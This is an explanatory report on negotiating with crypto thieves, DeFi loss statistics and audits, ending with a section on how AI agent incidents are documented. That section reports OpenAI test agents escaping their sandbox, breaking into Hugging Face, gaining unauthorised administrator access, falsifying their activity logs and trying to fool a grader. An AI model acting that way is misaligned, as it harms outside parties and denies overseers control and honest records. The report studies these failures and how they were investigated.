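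At 16:09 on September 7, nearly 22 hours after their first message, the hackers returned 3,400 BTC and kept 598.5, or about 15%. The argument over the reward had only begun. Greig (2026), in *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*, incorrectly describes a 12-hour negotiation that ended with the hackers keeping a reward. More encrypted messages followed the return, and then the hackers publicly posted a sad face, which Bitcoin Magazine's *Liquid Gets 3,400 BTC Back After On-Chain Talks* took as a sign that Blockstream objected to the size of the fee.

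Two days after the return, the hackers accused Blockstream of neglecting security and wrote, "You SHALL pay 10% using your own money as bug bounty". They said L-BTC holders would otherwise lose 15%. They also promised to publish the key to the encrypted conversation. Bitquery interprets the 10% as about 400 BTC, though the hackers didn't specify in the message what it was a percentage of.

Blockstream refused on September 11. According to 蕃新聞's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company didn't want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers. A week later, Narula noted that users still couldn't withdraw their bitcoin. The shared wallet was not full again until November 2. Liquid's governing federation didn't say who replaced the roughly 600 missing BTC, but Samson Mow, one of its directors, said Blockstream did.

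The hackers left their share untouched until November 28, when they split it between two new addresses, as CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026) reported. They then sent it through a mixer, according to EconoTimes' *Liquid Incident-Linked Wallets Move 598.5 Bitcoin (BTC) Through Wasabi CoinJoin* (2026). Antipov's Russian news report, *Ограбление на $320 млн. Часть вторая. Хакеры Liquid Network начали заметать следы* (2026), said hope of a voluntary return was fading fast.

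If Mow is right, refusing the demand cost Blockstream more than paying it would have. Paying the demand, as Bitquery reads it, would have cost about 400 BTC, assuming the hackers then returned everything else. Covering the loss cost about 600 BTC. The difference, roughly $16 million at September prices, is one estimate of what Blockstream paid to avoid setting the precedent.

### Were they white hats?

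Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet company Ledger, wrote that draining a bridge and then asking for contact "doesn't look like usual white hats practices". But he pointed out that criminals rarely try to contact their victims. One possibility he suggested was that the attackers were well-meaning people who had been experimenting heavily with recent language models and didn't know how to disclose a flaw responsibly.

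The hackers did give useful warnings. Blockstream's developers had written a fix for the relevant part of the software in August but had not released it. The hackers said the latest code was still at risk, and Blockstream added a second fix on September 8. It seems likely that the warning was correct and the August fix was not enough.

Even so, the label fits badly. The hackers could have demonstrated the flaw on a private copy of the network, but they practiced on the live one for a day, took more than nine-tenths of the reserve and chose their own fee. Safe Harbor would not have protected them, because they were not rescuing the money from another thief. Whatever they intended on September 6, by September 9 they were threatening to leave ordinary holders with a loss unless Blockstream paid, which is very close to a ransom demand.

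### What brings the money back

Three better-known recoveries went more smoothly. In 2021, a hacker took about $600 million from Poly Network, a cross-chain service, and returned almost all of it. Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* reports that the hacker turned down the bounty. Observers argued about whether the hacker was a white hat or a thief who found the money too hard to launder. The security firm SlowMist had said it knew the hacker's IP address and email, and Blockworks suggests this may have forced the return.

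After its loss in March 2023, Euler asked for 90% back within a day. When the thief didn't comply, it offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest. The thief sent some ether to a mixer and some to an address linked to North Korean hackers, so a return looked unlikely. But the thief then made large repayments and apologized on the blockchain, and by early April Euler said it had received everything recoverable.

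Near Intents, another cross-chain swap service, lost about $3.8 million around October 1, 2026. The next day, it told the attacker, "We have identified you, sir" (White, *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*). The attacker returned everything a day later and wrote, "we were in the wrong". Near Intents then stopped its investigation.

| Victim | Taken | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
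| Poly Network | about $600 million | $500,000 reward offered | almost all returned, reward declined |
| Euler | $197 million | 10% offered | all recoverable funds returned |
| Near Intents | $3.8 million | threat to pursue the attacker | everything returned |
| Liquid | about $320 million | 10% demanded by the hackers | 85% returned |
| Chainflip | $12.6 million | 10% offered | no return announced |

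In the three nearly complete recoveries, the attacker doesn't seem to have kept a 10% reward. Fear of identification, or difficulty in spending the money, may matter more than the offer. Three cases are too few to establish this, and a team's claim to have identified someone could be a bluff. The explanation about identification does fit what happened at Chainflip, where the attacker had received the initial funds through a mixer and perhaps doubted that the company's information would identify them.

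These cases also make bargaining look much more successful than it probably is. Attackers returned more than 90% of the money across all five, but Poly Network alone accounts for more than half of the total. Large recoveries become famous because they are surprising. When a thief ignores an offer and the deadline passes, many sites won't report it.

Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of every offer, including the ignored ones, and nobody appears to publish one. Overall recovery rates are a poor substitute because they combine negotiated returns with frozen tokens, white-hat rescues and sometimes, as in Balancer's figures, money that never left. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether an offer caused a return, because some thieves might have returned the money anyway.

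### What a victim can promise

The theft from Mango Markets, a trading and lending protocol on Solana, shows that a deal may give an attacker little legal protection. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of Mango's token, borrowed against his holdings at the inflated price and withdrew more than $110 million. Holders of the token then voted for a settlement in which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and they agreed to waive their claims and not to pursue a criminal investigation.

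The authorities arrested him in December anyway. The next month, Mango Labs, a company behind the protocol, sued him for the $47 million and argued that the settlement was made under duress. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, two federal regulators, also sued him. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

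Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He found that New York was the wrong place to try the two commodities charges, since Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because there was too little evidence that he had made a false statement to Mango Markets, which ran automatically and let anyone borrow. The ruling legally allowed prosecutors to retry the commodities charges in a proper court. Prosecutors may also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict.

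The wire fraud ruling partly resembles the earlier argument that The DAO's attacker had only used the code as written. But the ruling concerned one charge and the evidence at one trial, so it didn't make trades like Eisenberg's legal in general. The settlement was not what saved Eisenberg, because neither of the judge's reasons depended on it.

As with Safe Harbor, a victim can give up only its own claims. Prosecutors, regulators and depositors who never agreed to the deal can still go to court. Narula raises the possibility that L-BTC holders could sue Blockstream or an exchange, even if the holders eventually got their money back. An agreement with the hackers wouldn't have removed those claims.

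Accepting money in exchange for silence is also risky. In New York, it can be a crime to accept a benefit in exchange for not seeking a prosecution, although people who accept only what they reasonably think they are owed have a defense. Letting a sanctioned group keep a reward could create a separate legal problem, and a team bargaining with an anonymous address can't easily check who controls it.

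The thief's promises are weak for the same reason. A protocol can't sue an unknown person for failing to return the last 15%. At Liquid, the two sides hadn't even publicly stated what they had agreed to.

### The cost to the next victim

A team that has just lost its depositors' savings is better off making a deal to get 90% back than getting nothing. But future thieves may learn from each deal that they can fall back on making one too.

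In the earlier example, a thief with a 30% chance of keeping $10 million could expect $2.4 million after laundering costs. Suppose one theft in ten ends in a settlement that lets the thief keep 10%, and that in those cases neither side would otherwise have gotten the money. The thief's expected takings rise by $100,000, or about 4%, and victims recover an average of $900,000 per theft. Victims as a group therefore lose less, unless the prospect of settling increases the number of thefts by more than about a tenth.

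That suggests occasional deals do fairly little harm, but deals an attacker could rely on would be much more dangerous. The cautious researcher from the same example valued the gamble of stealing at only about $274,000, compared with the $1 million bounty. If she could count on keeping $1 million whenever the theft went wrong, the gamble would be worth about $1.9 million to her. Leaving aside her conscience and the risk of prison, stealing would then pay better than claiming the bounty.

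The problem is worse if the bounty is small. The Liquid hackers complained that Blockstream had set aside at most $1.5 million for security, and the 400 BTC they apparently wanted was worth about $32 million. A team could remove much of the temptation to steal instead of reporting by refusing to pay a thief more than it would have paid for a report. But once the money is gone, the team has a strong reason to break that rule, because its own depositors benefit from the deal while other projects' depositors bear most of the cost.

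### Loot that can't be handed back

Bargaining works best when the thief can return the stolen funds, has some reason to fear being traced, and can exchange messages with the victim that each side can verify. Liquid's case met all these conditions for a while. But its public channel also attracted impostors and carried a warning that the latest code was still unsafe. Liquid was effectively paused by then, but Bitquery notes that other blockchains ran the same software, and their operators learned of the danger at the same time as any thief reading the channel.

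With AI agents, the first condition is often missing, as it is for rescues. A thief can return stolen cryptocurrency, and an owner can change a leaked password without the thief's help. But someone who has copied a mailbox or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can return the files and keep a duplicate, and a promise to delete it is almost impossible to check. PowerSchool, a company that stores school records, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024. In May 2025 it said someone was trying to extort school districts with the same data.

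A thief who has copied data can still sell the victim an explanation of how the attack worked. The Liquid hackers sent Blockstream technical details along with their demands, and a company whose agent had leaked its customers' mail might badly want such details too. But paying for the explanation after the theft would encourage the next thief to copy the mail before offering one. A bug bounty can buy the same information while the mail is still private.

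## Have these practices made DeFi safer?

DeFi lost far less money to exploits in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022, but nearly all of the decline came from one kind of service, and losses rose sharply again in 2026. Some well-known types of attack have become rare, which suggests that developers learned from them. It is much harder to show that post-mortems, contests or bounties were the reason.

Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* covers 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025. It leaves out centralized exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' coins. Immunefi counted losses of $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025. The median loss per incident fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025.

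Most of the change involved bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains. They accounted for 73% of losses in 2022 and 3% in 2025. Applying those shares to the yearly totals gives:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | $1.91 billion | $20 million |
| Everything else | $710 million | $660 million |

Losses outside bridges therefore fell by only about 7%. Immunefi says DeFi held considerably more money by 2025, so the risk per dollar deposited probably fell further. The improvement in bridges also looks real, because operators retired or strengthened most of the designs that had relied on a handful of key-holders. The falling median is weaker evidence because the number of recorded incidents rose, possibly because trackers got better at noticing small thefts. That would lower the median even if large thefts were as common as before.

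### The thefts of 2026

The security firm Hacken counted $750.9 million in DeFi losses between April and June 2026, compared with $297.8 million in the same months of 2025, in its *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026). That is more than Immunefi counted in all of 2025, though the two firms may count losses differently. Two thefts in April, from Drift and Kelp, made up about three-quarters of Hacken's total. The Drift attackers had spent months deceiving staff, and Kelp lost $292 million.

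Kelp issues a token backed by ether, and its bridge used the messaging service LayerZero. Before such a bridge releases tokens, a verifier has to confirm that the message from the other blockchain is genuine. Kelp's bridge relied on a single verifier. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised systems outside the blockchain and used a forged message. The damage spread to the lending protocol Aave, which Immunefi says was left with up to $230 million in bad debt (loans no longer covered by their collateral). Depositors withdrew $13 billion from DeFi within 48 hours.

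At the time, 47% of the applications on LayerZero used the same minimal setup as Kelp. Immunefi attributes the theft to the North Korean group that had robbed the Ronin bridge four years earlier by obtaining five of its nine validator keys. Developers had mostly fixed the old bridges, but many then accepted a similar weakness in the messaging layer underneath.

Whether bridge losses have returned depends partly on how losses are classified. Gattermayer and colleagues recorded only $63 million in bridge losses for the first half of 2026, so they must have put the Kelp loss in another category. Counting it as a bridge loss would raise bridges' share of their total from 7% to 38%.

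Hacken reports that losses from smart contract flaws fell from $263.1 million to $87.7 million over the year, but the earlier figure presumably includes the $223 million theft in May 2025 from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Without that theft, losses would have roughly doubled, from about $40 million.

The loss totals that made headlines in autumn mostly concern centralized exchanges. PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in crypto losses for October, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). Binance, the world's biggest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion of that. Its co-chief executive said the attack involved a compromised laptop, according to Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). The theft is therefore hardly evidence about DeFi's contracts. In another October tally, the 44 incidents other than Binance's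 cost a combined $170 million or so, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026). PeckShield's November total was $268.8 million, about half of it from a French bank, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026).

DeFi also had thefts that autumn. Liquid lost about $320 million before the hackers returned most of it, and Near Intents and Chainflip lost much smaller sums. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that Hydration, a DeFi-focused blockchain, lost that amount after an attacker forged a price update. The monthly totals combine these cases with bank and exchange thefts, so they don't show how much DeFi alone lost.

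### Why the trackers disagree

For the first half of 2026, QuillAudits' *Quill Ledger* (2026), Gattermayer and colleagues, and CertiK (2026) give three different counts:

| Source | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| QuillAudits | 87 | $935 million |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | 135 | $940 million |
| CertiK | 344 | $1.31 billion |

Gattermayer and colleagues included 48 more incidents than QuillAudits but found only about $5 million more in losses. Small thefts barely affect the total because Kelp and Drift account for 61% of it, but they can greatly change the incident count and the median.

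CertiK covers crypto more broadly. Its October figure, for example, included phishing and the Binance theft. SlowMist keeps an even wider list, with 2,328 events and $39.1 billion in losses. It includes exchanges, wallets and some incidents with no known loss.

Trackers also differ in whether they subtract recovered money from losses. CertiK's October total was about $6.5 billion, or $3.47 billion after subtracting frozen and returned funds, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Both figures are defensible, but comparing the larger one with another firm's net figure would be meaningless.

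Thefts that affect several blockchains can be counted more than once. When Immunefi ranks blockchains, it assigns the whole loss to each one affected. The Balancer theft hit six, so adding up the rankings would count its $128 million loss as $768 million. Immunefi avoids this in its yearly totals by counting each theft once. Other errors are simple mistakes, such as InternetUA swapping the Kelp and Drift losses in its list of the year's largest thefts.

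### What auditors report and what causes losses

In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), Stefan Beyer of Oak Security, an audit firm, compared what auditors find with what thieves exploit. He used 23,818 findings that 22 security firms had published between January 2022 and March 2026, and 218 incidents from Rekt's archive, worth $7.76 billion.

| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of losses |
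|---|---|---|
| Logic errors, code quality and input checks | 37.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Stolen keys and phishing | negligible | 43.9% |

Much of the mismatch arises because an auditor who reads a contract can't see whether someone will steal an administrator's key. But successful audits would also produce a mismatch, because logic errors that auditors find and developers fix never cause a loss. The 3.8% could therefore be a sign that audits work. Beyer warns that the two sets describe different populations and does not conclude that audits are ineffective.

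His data also include $2.28 billion in losses at centralized exchanges, where stolen keys and phishing are the typical causes. He attributes 49.6% of all losses to what he calls human-vector attacks, which also include hijacked votes and compromised suppliers. Without the exchanges, the share could be as low as 29%. But he seems to have left Ronin out of this category, even though he describes it as a theft of keys. Adding it would raise the minimum to 40%. The mismatch probably holds for DeFi alone, but it is smaller than in the full data.

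Beyer also says that Critical and High findings made up a stable 15–17% of the total in every complete year, but his own figures put the share at 22.7% in 2022. It fell to 16.8% in 2023 and then gradually to 15.0% by 2025. This decline may not mean that code became safer, because a change in which firms published reports could also have produced it. The number of firms publishing reports grew from 12 to 17 between 2022 and 2024. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026) examined 160 audit reports in *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* and found that those firms don't share a definition of "High".

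### Thefts from audited protocols

Gattermayer and colleagues studied 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 to find out whether thieves had exploited something that auditors had examined. For each incident, they read every earlier public audit they could find and checked whether the part that failed was in scope.

They found an earlier audit for 68 incidents. The attacker's path lay outside every audit's scope in 46 of these and inside at least one audit's scope in 20, and two cases were unclear. The 46 accounted for 94.4% of losses across the 68 incidents. Without Kelp and Drift, which were both among the 46, thefts outside the scope made up 72.1% of losses and 67% of incidents, so they were more common than thefts inside it but not much larger on average.

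"Outside" covers two problems. Sometimes the thief used something no code audit would examine, such as a signing key at Taiko Bridge or a third-party website script at the betting service Polymarket. Stronger key security would help in these cases. In other cases, the team had deployed new contracts after the audit, and another audit might help.

In the 20 cases within the audit's scope, the median age of the closest relevant audit was 18 months. That doesn't prove that audits become less reliable with age, because thieves have also had more time to attack code that has been in use for longer. One person classified each case, and two of the researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that look beyond the agreed code. Still, the method is more informative than labeling a whole protocol "audited".

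An older study, *DeFi Auditing* by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, examined 43 attacks on audited projects up to April 2022 and checked what the audit reports had said about the exploited flaws. In 25 cases, the reports did not mention the flaw. In another 11, the auditors had looked for that type of flaw and missed it. In the other seven, they had reported it, but only two of the projects had fully fixed it.

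Qasse and colleagues describe two thefts that exploited known flaws. Auditors of the exchange Uranium initially rated an arithmetic error as low severity. The developers later recognized the danger and wrote a fix, but a thief took about $50 million in 2021 shortly before they released it. BetterBank's auditors also underrated a flaw but supplied a patch. The team launched without fully applying it and lost roughly $5 million in 2025. More disclosure alone would not have helped either team, since both already knew about the flaw.

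### Repeated mistakes, and some that became rare

The best evidence that DeFi has learned from past exploits comes from flash loans, which let anyone borrow large sums without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. Attackers used these loans to distort prices that lending protocols relied on. Immunefi attributes 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 to flash-loan attacks, but less than 1% of losses in 2025.

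A broader group of attacks, which covers both flash-loan price manipulation and reentrancy, the flaw that broke The DAO, fell from nearly 19% of losses in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. The dollar losses fell from almost $500 million to less than $7 million, so the smaller share isn't just a result of other thefts getting bigger. Developers now use price feeds that average over time and standard guards against reentrancy. These defenses target the mechanisms that earlier thefts revealed, which makes learning a more convincing explanation than luck. But a developer might have learned from a post-mortem, been told by an auditor, or copied a safe component without knowing why it was safe.

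Beyer reports that reentrancy also became less common in audits, falling from about 6% of findings to 3%. But his average for the whole period is only 2.1%. These figures are consistent only if the share fell to about 1% in between and then rose again, so they don't show a steady improvement.

Some old mistakes keep causing losses. The $26.4 million theft from Truebit in early 2026 exploited an arithmetic overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. Newer versions of Ethereum's main programming language block this by default, but Truebit's contract was old. At Hydration, the forged price update made a small amount of collateral appear worth billions of dollars, much like the misconfigured price feeds that DeFi developers have known about for years.

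Copied code is the clearest test of whether a team acts on an attack against someone else. In May 2021, an attacker took $45 million from the protocol PancakeBunny. Zhou and colleagues found that within two weeks, attackers had exploited three copies of the protocol in a similar way. The teams behind those copies had days to act on a public warning. After the Balancer theft, copycat attackers struck within an hour, leaving other teams almost no time to learn from it.

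Zhou and colleagues also looked for repeats by comparing the compiled code of 173 exploited contracts. They found 31 that were identical to another contract in the set and could in principle have been flagged in advance. But one theft often involves several copies of a contract, and only three separate incidents were exact repeats. When the researchers accepted 80% similarity, that number rose to 27. Their data end in April 2022, and repeating the comparison with current data would be a good way to find out whether teams now respond faster.

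### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Simple comparisons between audited and unaudited protocols give conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). The later, larger study by Landsman and colleagues found that audited protocols were more likely to suffer a theft, but this was no longer true when the researchers compared them with similar unaudited ones.

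The first result has a timing problem because Zhou and colleagues collected their list of audits in June 2022, after the attacks. An unaudited protocol that closed after a theft would stay unaudited, which makes audits look more protective than they were. A protocol that hired an auditor because of a theft would count as audited, which biases the result the other way.

Comparing the size of losses can mislead too. Hacken found that exploited protocols that had been audited lost an average of $6.3 million in early 2026, compared with $4.3 million for unaudited ones, according to BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026). Audited protocols may have lost more because they hold more money.

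Zhou and colleagues also modeled how much harm each attack caused. They found no strong evidence that audits and the ability to pause a protocol reduced harm (*p* = 0.21), but the model includes only attacked protocols, so it can't account for attacks that audits prevented. Harm was lower where teams responded better, measured by how fast they paused the protocol and whether they disclosed the incident. Disclosure can't recover lost money, but it might limit the fall in the protocol's token price, which the model also counts as harm. Alternatively, careful teams may be more likely both to disclose and to limit harm in other ways.

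The yearly trend is even harder to interpret, because so much else changed along with the disclosure practices:

- **Value at risk.** A protocol with ten times the deposits is a better target, even if its code is the same.
- **Attackers.** If thieves moved from DeFi to exchanges such as Bybit, which lost about $1.4 billion in 2025, DeFi losses would fall without any protocol becoming safer.
- **Tools.** Developers gained better monitoring and safer programming languages, while attackers gained AI.
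- **Code.** Teams replaced many of the weakest bridges, and new designs brought new flaws.

Chance also matters, because a few thefts dominate every total. In Beyer's data, eight incidents account for half of the losses. If DeFi suffered an average of two giant thefts a year, at random and with no change in its security, about one year in seven would have none and about one in 19 would have five or more. Either could be mistaken for a change in security. The low total for 2024 and the high one for 2026 are therefore less informative than they seem.

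There is some evidence that individual practices help. Landsman and colleagues, for example, found that bounty-style auditing was associated with fewer thefts. Nobody appears to have measured whether publishing a post-mortem makes other protocols safer.

### What data would settle it

A useful dataset would start with protocols that nobody has attacked. For each protocol, researchers would need its deposits over time and the dates of every audit, contest and bounty. They would also need the exact code each review covered and whether anyone checked the fixes. Qasse and colleagues found that audit reports often omit the code version or the fix check. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-7512, would record on the blockchain which contract an audit covered and when, which would at least solve the problem of missing code versions.

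Researchers would also need data on the thefts that were prevented. A private bounty report that prevents a $50 million theft leaves no loss to count, and the person who reported the flaw may need permission to publish it. Bounty platforms could release the type and severity of each paid flaw, the date of the fix and the money at risk, after a delay and without naming the client.

A platform could remove much of the doubt about contests by offering free ones to a random half of the protocols that apply, then comparing thefts between the two halves. But thefts from any one protocol are rare, so the experiment would need many protocols. If 5% of protocols suffered a theft each year and a contest halved that rate, it would need about 1,800 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect within a year. Zhou and colleagues found only 776 protocols on the two blockchains they studied, and Code4rena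 ran contests for 114 projects in its busiest documented year.

The effect of post-mortems would be easier to study, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for thefts. On the day a team publishes a post-mortem, researchers could search the ledger for other contracts with the same flaw, then check each week how many the owners had fixed, paused or emptied. They could compare flaws that teams explained early and in detail with similar flaws that teams explained late or not at all. The comparison would need care because teams don't choose at random when to publish, but it would measure whether owners acted on the warning.

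## How are agent exploits and failures written up today?

No public ledger records what AI agents do, so people comparing incidents must rely on what companies, researchers, courts and journalists choose to publish. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026, puts that material into one format. The most detailed write-ups so far concern a break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

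### What 487 records can show

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' posts, court records and press reports. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, and 52 other leads didn't meet that requirement. One person settled the labels, and a second checked every record with the existing labels visible, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

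The registry counts harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence:

| How the event became public | Records | With documented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Even a demonstration can do harm. In one of the three, code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent.

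Agent failures usually become public because they did damage. A near miss, such as an agent almost deleting a database, probably leaves no public trace, so the table's 95% isn't the share of all agent failures that cause harm. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents in use and the number of tasks they perform, which the registry doesn't have.

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve harm, but that share depends mostly on who publishes. If researchers released another 200 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Harm occurred in 24% of them, but the share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific security website and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

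A comparison by autonomy is just as easy to misread. In the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of cases involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This gap can't be taken at face value, because most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers reported before any harm occurred. In a separate calculation on the full catalog, Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of disclosure types, and the shares became 42% and 45%, though some of the groups were too small for a precise adjustment.

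The published accounts also leave out facts that an investigator would want. The registry has a field for the level of access an agent's tools gave it, but that field is blank in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguards performed. Too few records include a financial loss for the researchers to analyze losses.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. All 1,054 agent tests in InjecAgent involve an instruction planted by an attacker, so they would not have covered a failure like the deleted database at Replit. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what counts as an incident.

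### Five accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From OpenAI's side this was an agent failure, since no attacker had directed the agents, but Hugging Face saw only an intruder.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on July 16, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. When its staff tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a downloadable model on its own machines instead.

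OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Its own monitoring raised an alert two days later. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI announced its role the next day, though it had taken a week to find out.

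On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details than the announcement gave, and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. Hugging Face then published a minute-by-minute timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates it to July 27 and names four authors.

The last two accounts, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out together on August 26. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two reports, and Fortune (2026) gives the length of the timeline.

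| Account | Date | Length | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice | July 16 | blog post | its own logs |
| OpenAI's admission | July 21 | blog post | early findings from its own investigation |
| Hugging Face's timeline | July 27 | 23 printed pages | about 17,600 logged actions, with commands quoted |
| OpenAI's technical report | August 26 | 37 pages | its own systems and the agents' records, plus details from Hugging Face |
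| Wijk and colleagues | August 26 | 91 pages | about 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |

The accounts are not fully independent of one another. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and the outside investigation informed OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not include checking its claims.

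Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's timeline, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues give a partial account, saying that the instructions told the agents to solve each task in one specified way and warned that other approaches would fail.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more useful on how people missed the warnings, which outsiders could not have learned from Hugging Face's logs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. They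 repaired the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. According to the report, the leaders handling the July response didn't realize how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI was still reviewing those decisions when it published. It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check this, and it may be a weak test because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its retrospective analysis. If the current system includes those improvements, it was partly designed to catch this incident.

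### A first explanation that didn't hold up

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic grader. The agents believed this grader would also check whether they had found each answer in the approved way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

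OpenAI's August summary also reports that most of the agents already had the answers, but still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It adds that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The difference matters to other companies that run such tests. If the agents were trying to steal answers, a company might concentrate on hiding them better. If they were trying to make impossible tasks look solved, the company also needs to remove broken tasks and let agents report that they can't finish.

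Early analysts of the Balancer theft also got the cause wrong, but a sound explanation appeared within three hours because anyone could examine the ledger. In this case, the fuller explanation took five weeks and required OpenAI to open its records.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and it set the terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators could describe these terms in general. They also state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

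The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until July 19. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

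OpenAI handed over the data in stages, so the investigators' own timeline shows what partial access would have cost:

- **First visit, planned as the only one.** They began with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. The full set of messages arrived late on the final day. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.
- **Second visit.** They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the sender of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI later ran a larger check and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.
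- **Third visit.** OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They could now trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had sent them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. The falsifications appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to an agent that was directing much of the work. A report written after the first visit would probably have missed both findings.

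The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

By July 19, agents had gained control of systems that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered them, but they also couldn't check this, because their transcripts didn't cover those last days.

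Without the main model, they also couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved better or worse under different circumstances. METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this. It has asked for broad access, including running the models and analyzing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

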